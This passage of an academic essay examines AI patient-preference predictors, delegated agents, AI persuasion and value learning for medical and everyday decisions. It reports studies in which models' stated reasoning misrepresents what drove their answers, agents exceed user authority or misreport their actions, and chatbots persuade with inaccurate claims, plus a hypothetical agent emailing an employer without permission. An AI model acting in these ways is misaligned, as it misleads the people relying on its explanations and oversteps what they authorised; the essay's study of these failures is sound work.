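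*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a different test, which inserts mistakes into a model's reasoning or rewords it and checks whether the answer changes. A model that gives the same answer despite a serious inserted mistake probably was not relying on that reasoning. The models tested relied heavily on their stated steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning.

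Later models trained specifically to reason have done better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave three of them exam questions containing a cue that influenced their answers. These models described the cue's influence much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful, though not entirely faithful. One warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. A hospital could check for this by asking a P4 whether Ben would want the ventilator and, separately, whether he would refuse it.

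A model's reasoning can also mislead by leaving things out. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors. Everything in the explanation of Ben's refusal about his children is true, but the explanation also omits key factors.

These experiments mostly use artificial questions, so we can't infer from them how often a P4 would give a misleading explanation. But explaining an answer accurately may be harder for a fine-tuned P4 than for the models tested. Those models could point to the planted cue in the question, whereas fine-tuning spreads what a P4 learns from Ben's emails across its parameters. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026), no current method can reliably trace a P4's output back to a particular message.

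A small medical study found a similar gap between what models reported and what they did. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models, all from before the current generation, on two cases drawn from American care records. Each model made one treatment recommendation when the patient expressed no preferences and another when the patient said, for example, that quality of life mattered more than length of life. It rated how aggressive each recommendation was from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change.

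A small change may be appropriate, since a patient with chest discomfort might need much the same care whatever she values. The direction of the changes is more worrying. Gemini 3 Pro always reported that the patient's values had influenced its recommendation, but the recommendation moved in the expected direction only 62.5% of the time. When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning, its recommendations became, if anything, slightly less responsive to them. The main experiment had only 104 trials, and the models rated their own recommendations, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a hospital should not treat a model's statement that it considered Ana's faith as evidence that her faith affected the recommendation.

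### Searching the record instead

Marchegiani thinks hospitals should not use a P4 even if it is often right. She argues that a prediction must be both accurate and based on the patient's own expressed beliefs and values. If the patient's record contains relevant evidence, she says, doctors and relatives should read it directly, and if it doesn't, the P4 has nothing personal to base its prediction on.

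Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long conversation about the right to die, Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed. Her message shows when she said this, to whom and how seriously. Marchegiani argues that fine-tuning discards this context and learns only the pattern of words. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns from its general training. It might predict that she would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films, if people who do both tend to refuse it. It would then be relying on group statistics after all, but Alice's family might not realise this, especially if the model wrote in her style.

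Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever. It would search Alice's messages for anything relevant to the decision and quote her exact words with the date and source, sorted into statements for and against treatment. This would work well for Ben, because his daughter would see the emails about the bills and could correct the mistake at once.

The distinction between a record that contains relevant evidence and one that does not is less clear than Marchegiani suggests. Ana may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have written letters about her mother's last months, a sermon she admired and a friend who gave up chemotherapy. She doesn't answer the doctors' question in any of them, but together they might show what she believes about prolonging death. Marchegiani could reasonably reply that a good search would find all three letters and let Ana's sister put them together, but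 her sister would find this much harder with three hundred letters.

Sorting quotations also requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, the retriever lists Alice's organ donor registration among the signs that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But many people who want every possible treatment are willing to donate their organs if it fails. A relative who saw the registration under that heading might give it a meaning Alice never intended.

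A program could combine the two approaches by finding the relevant letters and then arguing from them, quoting each one. This would be closer to how the models worked in the interview study by Park and colleagues, which Earp and colleagues cite in support of the P4. Marchegiani points out that those models read each person's interview directly, without being fine-tuned on it. Her worry that years of messages would be too long for a model to read matters less if a search first selects the important ones. Engineers could also more easily test what the prediction depends on, because they could remove a letter and ask again without retraining the model.

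### If a person checks the reasons

How the program reached its prediction matters less if a person checks the reasons and makes the decision. Suppose John's wife reads his email to Jack, remembers how upset he was about Jack's father, and refuses treatment because of what John wrote. Her reason is the same whether the program had good or bad grounds for picking out the email, and would be the same if she had found it by chance. Makins's distinction between a prediction and the decision someone makes with it fits this case well.

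But John's wife can check only what the program shows her. She can confirm that John wrote the email, but she may not know that he wrote another one ten years later, after meeting a stroke survivor who was glad to be alive. If the program had predicted refusal because of John's age and then looked for supporting evidence, it might have quoted the first email and ignored the second. So the basis of the prediction still matters when it affects which evidence the program selects. John's wife could partly protect herself by asking the program for the strongest evidence against its prediction.

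Her check also does little if she reads the prediction first and feels obliged to agree. Earp and colleagues discuss a concern from Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues that families under strain may find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist. Rahimzadeh fears that relatives who disagree with the prediction will feel they have to prove their case. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives who disagree with doctors already have to support their view, and that families could choose not to consult the P4. A hospital could also show relatives the emails before the prediction, so they form their own view first.

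### Views the person has dropped

Alice's record could contain old views as well as new ones. In another version of Marchegiani's example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Hundreds of her messages repeat this teaching. Recently she told a close friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking the question, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to predict that Alice would want life support, because the old view appears far more often in her messages.

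Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls treating outdated values as current ones the "frozen self" error, and recommends that systems record when patients express or update their wishes. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old material, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago. Recording dates would help in Alice's case, but a program that always preferred the latest message would treat one night of doubt as proof that she had given up a belief she has organised her life around for decades. Phillips and Wendler would follow the values she held when she last had capacity, so whoever decides must find out whether she had abandoned the old ones by then.

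Alice's family would probably get this wrong too, since she has been hiding her doubts from them. The messages to her friend are the best evidence of what she now thinks, but a retriever would show them to her family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. That person could protect Alice's secret by telling her family only that there was good evidence she would refuse. But the family would then have to accept the conclusion without seeing her reasons, much as they would with an unexplained prediction, and Alice might have cared about their seeing those reasons too.

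### Permission to be modelled

Earp and colleagues think people should ideally be asked in advance whether they want a P4, which records it may use, and how much weight its predictions should have against their relatives' views. They list four options for patients who were never asked. A hospital could obtain consent from a surrogate, use only public information that data protection law does not restrict, go ahead without consent, or not use a P4. They do not choose between these, except to say that hospitals should at first follow existing law and ethical standards.

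Using only public information protects private letters, but it may leave the program with the least reliable evidence, because people often write social media posts to make an impression on others. Earp and colleagues reply that people can do the same when they plan their care with a doctor, for instance by playing up religious or family values. They also point out that a hospital could run a P4 on its own computers, so no outside company would see the data. That would not stop relatives from learning what the patient had kept from them. It also would not protect the people she wrote to, such as Jack, who did not agree to let a hospital read about his father's stroke.

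Permission to use someone's letters is also different from permission to let a prediction affect her treatment. John wrote to Jack to comfort him, and probably did not know that a doctor might one day treat the email as evidence. According to Marchegiani, Annoni holds that following a preference can respect autonomy only if the preference comes from a specific act of self-determination. An advance directive is such an act, but most emails are not. Marchegiani answers that a long exchange in which someone decides to become an organ donor can be one too. Annoni (2024) still sees a use for the P4, arguing in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that it could honour a patient's unique identity and relieve some of the burden on relatives.

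Advance permission would answer part of Annoni's objection. If Ana had learned how a P4 works and asked her doctors to use one, they would be following her own decision when they followed its prediction, much as if she had named her sister as her surrogate. Her permission would not make the basis of the prediction her own, just as naming her sister would not make her sister's reasoning her own.

### Asking while the patient can answer

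Several critics think anyone organised enough to authorise a P4 should write an advance directive instead. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning care in advance affects medical decisions at the end of life.

They report a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that could combine the two. A P4 would draft an advance directive while the person still had capacity, and she would correct and approve it. If the draft included reasons, Ben could have found the passage about bankrupting his children and asked someone whether it was true. But people might approve whatever the program wrote, as they do with many forms.

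Hospitals seem closer to using AI to ask patients about their wishes than to predict them. Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that AI surrogates had not yet reached clinical practice. In July 2026, Northeastern University reported a pilot study in which an AI voice assistant talked with older emergency patients about what they would want at the end of life. Of the 55 patients, 49 completed the conversation, and most were satisfied with it. Such a conversation could record a patient's reasons in her own words if the assistant asked for them.

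## What may a system decide for someone who is able to choose?

The emergency patients who talked to the voice assistant could say what they wanted, so nobody had to guess. Most people who use decision software can do the same. Suppose Clara, another invented patient, has cancer and is choosing between two courses of chemotherapy. One would probably give her a few more months of life, and the other would make her less ill. She has capacity, so in Enoch's terms she has sovereignty over her treatment, and even a program that could predict her choice perfectly would have no right to make it for her.

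But other people and programs make many smaller decisions that lead up to hers. Somebody chooses which treatments to tell her about, which to recommend, and what happens if she never answers the hospital's letter. If she asks a digital assistant to make the arrangements, it will settle details she never thinks about. The endorsement test applies to all these decisions because others make them for her and any of them can shape what happens to her.

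### Presenting options

Clara's hospital cannot describe every cancer drug to her. On the preference view, leaving one out doesn't wrong her if she would never have chosen it, so a hospital with an accurate enough predictor could shorten her list to a single treatment. On the endorsed-reasons view, the hospital needs a reason for leaving a drug out that she would accept. It could leave out a drug because it doesn't work on her type of tumour, but not because the hospital earns less from it, even if she would have turned the drug down anyway. She might accept "you wouldn't have picked it" from a travel site that hides the fiftieth hotel, but probably not from a hospital, because she works out what she wants partly by comparing treatments.

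Social media companies select from far more options. A typical feed shows each user the posts she is most likely to like, share, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, examined whether people want the posts this method selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the site's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user whether she wanted to see tweets like each of these.

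The algorithm selected tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. In the 2023 preprint of the study, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter had found in its own experiments that ranking keeps people on the site longer, so the time they spend there doesn't reliably show whether they want the political tweets they see.

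Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values they professed in autumn 2024. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm made more prominent. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not. The algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. A repeat of the study found a slight positive match for Republicans.

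A preference theorist can answer that an angry reply is bad evidence of what someone wants, and that the site should go by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person according to that person's own answers. The new feeds were less angry and partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers point out that half of the tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

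The endorsement test gives a similar result. Few people would accept "you will probably answer this in anger" as a good reason to show them a post, but many would accept "you agree with it". The test therefore protects users from a company's reasons for showing them things, but not from their own wish to hear only one side.

### Recommending a treatment

Ranking Clara's treatments requires a judgement about what matters. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem about IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early program that sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, it ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering the quality of the extra life. If Clara cared more about feeling well, she would find her preferred treatment ranked lower for a reason she rejects. In *Computer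 knows best?* (2019), McDougall warned that fixed and hidden values in such software could bring back paternalistic medicine. She wanted the values to be adjustable, so that the software could respond to each patient's goals and prompt doctors to discuss them.

A single number can contain a hidden value judgement. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes software that estimates the probability that a spot on a scan is cancer, and recommends follow-up if the probability is above a threshold such as 80%. The doctor sees the recommendation but not the probability. Suppose a patient regards an unnecessary follow-up as a loss of F and a missed cancer as a loss of M. If the probability of cancer is p, follow-up is the better choice for her when

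pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

An 80% threshold is therefore right only for a patient who thinks an unnecessary follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer. A patient who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up should have a threshold of 20%. If the spot has a 50% chance of being cancer, the software should recommend follow-up to the second patient but not to the first, even if both agree on the probability.

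A hospital could let software estimate the probabilities and leave the values to patients. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* doubts that this would be enough, because people may also need to understand why a factual estimate meets the standards it should meet. Still, this division would let Clara disagree with the ranking without disputing the medical estimates.

One reply to McDougall is that doctors were free to ignore Watson's advice, but they could correct the program's values only if they could see them. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review covering 26 studies of Watson, reports that agreement between its recommendations and those of specialist teams ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease, where comfort often competes with length of life,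 but it was also lower in hospitals that had trouble getting the recommended drugs. Agreement between Watson and the doctors also doesn't show that the treatment was what the patient wanted.

Doctors have unstated values too. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a patient survey, recorded concerns about autonomy and attention to the individual 125 times in connection with doctors and 69 times with AI. McDougall herself argued in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that programs like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions. A program that made patients' priorities explicit might do better than a hurried consultation.

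It would matter how the program learned Clara's priorities. On the preference view, the hospital could set the program's values from a prediction of what she cares about, without telling her, as long as the prediction was right. On the endorsed-reasons view, it should be able to give her its reason for putting a treatment first, such as "this one would probably leave you well enough to travel". Clara can answer, so nobody needs to imagine whether she would accept that reason. The program should also ask her about trade-offs. The Canadian patients gave almost everything the highest rating, so a doctor can learn little from asking whether comfort matters.

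### Setting a default

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. For example, Clara's hospital might book her in for the stronger chemotherapy unless she objects. Thaler and Sunstein, whose libertarian paternalism came up earlier, argue that organisations often have to set some default and should therefore choose a helpful one. In *Nudge* (2008) they say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". By this standard, an employer may enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out, provided the staff judge themselves better off for it.

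This is a form of endorsement test, because the person's own judgement settles whether the default is good. But people judge the default's result, whereas the endorsement test concerns the reason for it. Suppose the employer chose the pension because the provider pays the employer a commission. The staff might be glad to have the pension and still reject that reason, so the default would meet Thaler and Sunstein's standard but fail the endorsement test. Conversely, an employee with expensive debts might accept "most new staff mean to enrol and forget" as a good reason for the default, yet be worse off because of the default.

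Thaler and Sunstein's standard is also unclear about when people should judge. Sunstein later distinguished several kinds of case. A driver using satellite navigation knows where she wants to go, and the directions help her get there. Someone trying to give up smoking may want help with self-control. The standard is harder to apply when people have no clear preference beforehand, or when the nudge creates the preference by which they later judge it. For example, employees who have been saving for ten years may be glad of the pension partly because they are used to it.

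The economist Robert Sugden thinks this difficulty goes much deeper. In a 2016 article with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he discusses Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which comes first. Thaler and Sunstein would have the cafeteria work out what Joe would choose with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. But even then, Joe might want cake more when he sees it first, and he would not be making a mistake. He may therefore have no settled preference, and a manager who claims to have found one may be relying on her own opinion about diet. Sugden also questions how many people want others to nudge them towards healthier habits, since saying that you ought to eat less cake is not the same as asking someone to move it.

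The manager can meet the endorsement test without discovering what Joe truly prefers. Something has to come first in the line, and she could tell him, "We put the fruit first because most people would be healthier if they ate more of it." If Joe accepts that, the arrangement passes. If he replies that his diet is none of her business, she needs a different reason, such as a vote among the customers. Sugden thinks economists should address their recommendations to the people concerned rather than to a benevolent planner acting for them. A manager who explains the order of the food to Joe does something similar.

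Explaining a default matters because many people never notice it. The hospital can't treat Clara's silence as acceptance of its reason for booking the stronger treatment, since she may not have opened the letter. Chemotherapy is hard on the body and the hospital can ask her, so she would have little cause to accept any justification for letting her silence decide. A preference theorist might defend the booking if most patients want that treatment and can easily cancel, but Clara would still have little cause to accept it.

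### Acting as a delegate

Clara chooses the milder treatment and tells an AI agent, a program that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself, to book the sessions and deal with her insurer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes this kind of delegation as an exercise of the user's own autonomy. Unlike the predictors in earlier cases, the agent has her actual instruction.

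*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the record of such an instruction a mandate. It covers the agent's goal, scope, duration, constraints and permitted level of risk. The user creates the mandate herself and can revoke it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines the right to use an agent on one's online accounts in a similar way. The agent acts only as the user's representative and may do only what she has authorised and could do herself, and she must be able to withdraw her authorisation.

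On the preference view, Clara's mandate is mainly evidence of what she wants, so if the agent correctly predicts that she would like her employer to know about her diagnosis, it may send the email. On the endorsed-reasons view, the mandate is itself the agent's ground for acting. Clara asked the agent to book the sessions, which is a good reason to book them, but she didn't ask it to send the email. The agent might have another reason for sending it, such as getting her more paid leave, and she might even agree that the reason was good. She could still object that the agent had no right to tell anyone. Enoch's absent colleague would have lent his book but resents the borrower who didn't ask, and Clara has a stronger complaint, because the agent could have asked her in seconds. The endorsement test is therefore not enough to fix the scope of a delegation, which depends on what she actually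 authorised.

No mandate covers everything, however. "Book the sessions" doesn't specify mornings or afternoons, and Clara would soon give up on an agent that asked her about every detail. The endorsement test is more useful for filling such gaps. The agent may choose afternoons because she sleeps badly, but not because the clinic pays for afternoon bookings. Clara can also make the delegation conditional, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) contrasts with giving an agent unlimited authority. For instance, she could let it accept any appointment within ten miles but require it to ask about anything further away.

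Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described agents departing from their users' expectations, leaving out complaints that an agent was not capable enough. The failures ranged from exceeding the user's authority to misreporting what the agent had done. The researchers also questioned 73 experienced users, who thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. They cite another study in which users often regretted letting an agent act when it overstepped its authority, even though they rated the result as successful. Their regret is difficult to explain if people care only about getting what they prefer.

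Nearly three-quarters of the posts describing failures came from programming communities, so patients might react differently. But the limits that student users set in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) would suit Clara too. They gave an agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes tasks, but wanted it to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible or visible to other people.

The two views also differ on revocation. Suppose Clara tells the agent to stop arranging the chemotherapy. A preference theorist would treat this as new evidence about what she wants, and one who goes by informed preferences might discount it if Clara has misread a leaflet about side effects. On the endorsed-reasons view, the agent has lost its justification for acting, because she no longer wants it to act for her. It must stop, though it may point out her mistake.

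She might have foreseen this and told the agent to ignore her if she panicked the night before a session. Her reason would be sensible, and she might thank the agent a week later for keeping the appointment. But an advance directive takes effect when a person loses capacity, and a frightened patient usually still has capacity. The agent could remind her of what she said earlier and offer to call a nurse, but the decision to cancel is still hers.

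The power to revoke does little for Clara if she learns of a step only after it has happened. She cannot take back an email that her employer has read. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also notes that the user does not directly observe an agent's internal state, and that the agent's record may differ from that state. Reading the log afterwards therefore cannot replace being able to stop the agent before it acts.

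### When the system changes the person's mind

So far we have assumed that Clara's judgements are her own. But a program that explains, recommends and answers questions may change what she accepts as a good reason. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but it protects people only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

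In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired thousands of people with either an AI system or a human persuader to discuss British policy questions. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the subjects and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

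The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about equal effects. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims.

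This is a serious problem for the endorsement test, which requires a person to know the relevant facts. If a chatbot tells Clara forty things about chemotherapy and six are false, she may sincerely accept a reason she would reject if she knew the truth. She would be in the same position as Ben, except that her mistake would have come from a program.

In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), people whom an AI argued into a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative than people whom it argued out of one. Their higher ratings were no sign that it had treated them well. Later corrections reversed the AI's effect on beliefs, and telling it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. Correcting the false claims and asking the person again, as the nurse could have done with Ben,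 therefore seems to work on beliefs that come from a chatbot too.

People may also resist a machine's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which everyone talked to the same kind of AI, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. A patient who stays quiet while a program recommends a treatment may therefore have given up on persuading it rather than accepted its reasons.

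Other evidence suggests that these effects are smaller in everyday life. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had shifted by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that we still see no sign, outside experiments, of the influence their results would lead us to expect.

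These results are less reassuring about Clara's decision than about elections. A voter has months to hear the other side and may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas Clara would bring up chemotherapy herself and might talk about little else for a week. If the program changed her mind on Monday and treatment began on Wednesday, the effect would fade by the following spring, too late to help her.

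In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. On their definition, an interaction disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. Deferring to the AI does not by itself count as disempowerment. In their example, someone cares about a forest but is too busy to write to the council about a plan to clear it. If she has an AI draft her letter and the letter fails to express her view, she has acted against her values even though she never changed her mind.

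Transcripts seldom reveal what people value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and about health and wellbeing, at about 5%. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Another AI model rated the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

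Users rated the flagged conversations more favorably than average. A preference theorist who relied on these ratings would conclude that people were getting what they wanted, and a company that trained its models on the ratings would produce more such conversations. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. Clara is entitled to say, "Just tell me which one to take," but a program that respects her would give its reason along with its answer, so that she can make the decision herself if she would never have used that reason.

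### Helping people choose

Some people can choose only with help. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which includes the power to make decisions that the law will uphold. It also requires states to give them access to the support they may need to use that power. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention interprets the article to mean that states must abolish systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person based on her best interests, and must offer supported decision-making instead.

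A supporter might explain a treatment in plain words, bring photographs of the clinic, or interpret the gestures of someone who does not speak. The person may refuse or end this support at any time, and states may not require her to pass a test of mental capacity to receive it. If others cannot establish what she wants after significant efforts, they must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on her best interests.

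Supported decision-making suits the endorsed-reasons view because a supporter can ask for a person's reasons instead of guessing them. Suppose Daniel, who has a learning disability, refuses an operation. A predictor could show that men like him usually refuse. A supporter might learn that he thinks he would have to stay in hospital forever, and explain that he would be home by Friday. English law already requires something similar, since nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed.

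The committee's demand to abolish substitute decisions is more controversial. Australia, Canada and Norway have declared that they understand the convention to allow such decisions in some circumstances. Ana cannot choose while she is unconscious, however much support she has, so somebody has to decide for her. Deciding by the best interpretation of her will and preferences looks very much like substituted judgment, and calling it support could make it harder to see who made the decision and on what grounds.

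Other critics are concerned about people whose present wishes conflict with their lasting ones. In 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's position could deprive people with severe mental illness of treatment and so undermine their other rights. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests distinguishing "will" from "preferences" in the convention's phrase "will and preferences". For him, a person's will is her deep and fairly stable commitments, while her preferences are what she wants at the moment. If a woman in a manic episode wants to give away her house, but has always cared above all about leaving it to her children, Szmukler would follow her lasting commitment to her children.

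This is close to Watson's distinction between valuing and wanting, and it gives a more plausible answer about the house than doing what she asks. But it lets other people overrule a disabled person by claiming to know her better than she knows herself, which is what the committee set out to prevent. Their claim is more credible if she said the same thing when she was well.

A supporter can also make the decision while appearing only to help. Daniel's sister might keep rephrasing the question until he gives the answer she wants. General Comment No. 1 requires safeguards against undue influence, and lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of it. An observer might see none of these in a friendly chatbot that sends Daniel 300 words at a time. Limiting the chatbot to short messages would help, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI restricted this way lost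 its advantage over people. If the operation can wait, somebody else could ask Daniel again a few days later, without the chatbot, what he wants and why.

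## Can value learning recover a person's reasons as well as their preferences?

A supporter can ask Daniel why he refuses the operation. Most software that adapts to people works from their choices instead, such as which film a viewer picks or which of two answers a reader prefers. Value learning covers methods by which an AI system infers what people want or value from their behaviour, comparisons or words. A program with data only on Daniel's behaviour would have no record of why he refuses, so it would still predict a refusal after somebody had told him he would be home by Friday.

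### From choices to scores

Value learning usually represents what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. Nobody can observe the scores, so the program has to work backwards from choices, and for that it needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. It can't assume that people always take the best option, because a single slip would then rule out the right reward function. Designers therefore usually assume that people choose sensibly but with some noise. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to an exponential of its value:

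P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

V(a) is the value the person expects from action a. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more often.

When there are only two options, A and B, the probabilities must add up to 1, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the reward function. Engineers use this comparison model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Raters, often paid contractors, compare two answers to the same question. A program finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, and the engineers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. If β is 1, an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more wins 88% of the time. Conversely,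 if raters pick A over B 88 times in 100, the program infers a gap of about two points. Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to every answer changes none of the probabilities.

The program scores A without using the raters' reasons for choosing it. One rater may have picked A because it was accurate and another because it was flattering, but both choices raise A's score by the same amount.

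### Two explanations of the same refusals

Suppose that before their strokes, Ana and Ben each answered twenty questions about imagined illnesses and refused treatment every time. In every question a machine would have kept them alive after their bodies had failed, and both assumed that their families would have to pay. A programmer writes down two reward functions that might explain the refusals. Let m be 1 if the treatment uses a machine to hold off death and 0 if it does not. Let c be 1 if the patient believes the family will pay and 0 otherwise. Refusing scores 0, and accepting scores

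Ana's function: R = 1 − 5m

Ben's function: R = 1 − 5c

The 1 stands for the ordinary benefit of treatment. In all twenty questions m and c are both 1, so accepting scores −4 on either function. With β at 1, both functions give a 98% chance of refusal on each question and about a 70% chance of refusal on all twenty. The answers therefore can't distinguish between the functions, and two hundred more questions of the same kind would not help. The functions give different scores only for treatments that involve the machine without the bill or the bill without the machine.

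| Treatment | Chance of refusal, Ana's function | Chance of refusal, Ben's function |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, family pays | 98% | 98% |
| Machine, free | 98% | 27% |
| Ordinary operation, family pays | 27% | 98% |
| Ordinary operation, free | 27% | 27% |

The programmer could learn a lot by asking one question about a free ventilator. If the patient accepts it, that answer is about 41 times as likely on Ben's function as on Ana's. A refusal is weaker evidence, only 3.7 times as likely on Ana's function as on Ben's, because the model is noisy and someone like Ben would still refuse a free ventilator about a quarter of the time. Three refusals would favour Ana's function by about 49 to 1. But the programmer has to suspect that money matters before thinking of the question. Rid and Wendler's proposed survey leaves out costs, so it could not distinguish the two patients however many people answered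 it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same difficulty with a choice between coffee and peppermint tea. Someone picks the coffee for its taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, we could predict the choice just as well by supposing that the person cares only about the colour of the cup. Swapping the cups would show which explanation is right.

### Putting reasons into the theory of choice

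In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to build reasons into the formal theory of choice, which normally takes preferences as given. They start from the facts about each option that motivate a person. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of these facts, and the person prefers one option to another if the motivating facts true of it rank higher. In their example, the facts are whether health care is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for the person choosing. Someone motivated by both, who gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, prefers expensive care for all to cheap care for some. If only the price motivates her, she prefers the cheap care, even though her weights haven't changed.

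Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can represent a person's preferences, however her motivations change, exactly when two conditions hold. She must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating facts. And when a new fact starts to motivate her, her preference between two options must stay the same if the fact is true of neither. For example, starting to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux should not change how she ranks two restaurants that serve no wine.

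The two reward functions for Ana and Ben are simple cases of this theory. Ana and Ben could share all their weights and differ only in which facts motivate them. The theory also distinguishes two ways Ben might come to accept a ventilator. If the nurse tells him who pays, he learns that his children would not have to, and c changes from 1 to 0 in his reward function. He would still refuse any treatment they did have to pay for. If he instead quarrels with his children and stops caring about their finances, the cost to them no longer motivates him, and its weight changes from 5 to 0. A program that recorded only his new answer would miss this difference, and would get his next choice wrong if a treatment did cost his family money.

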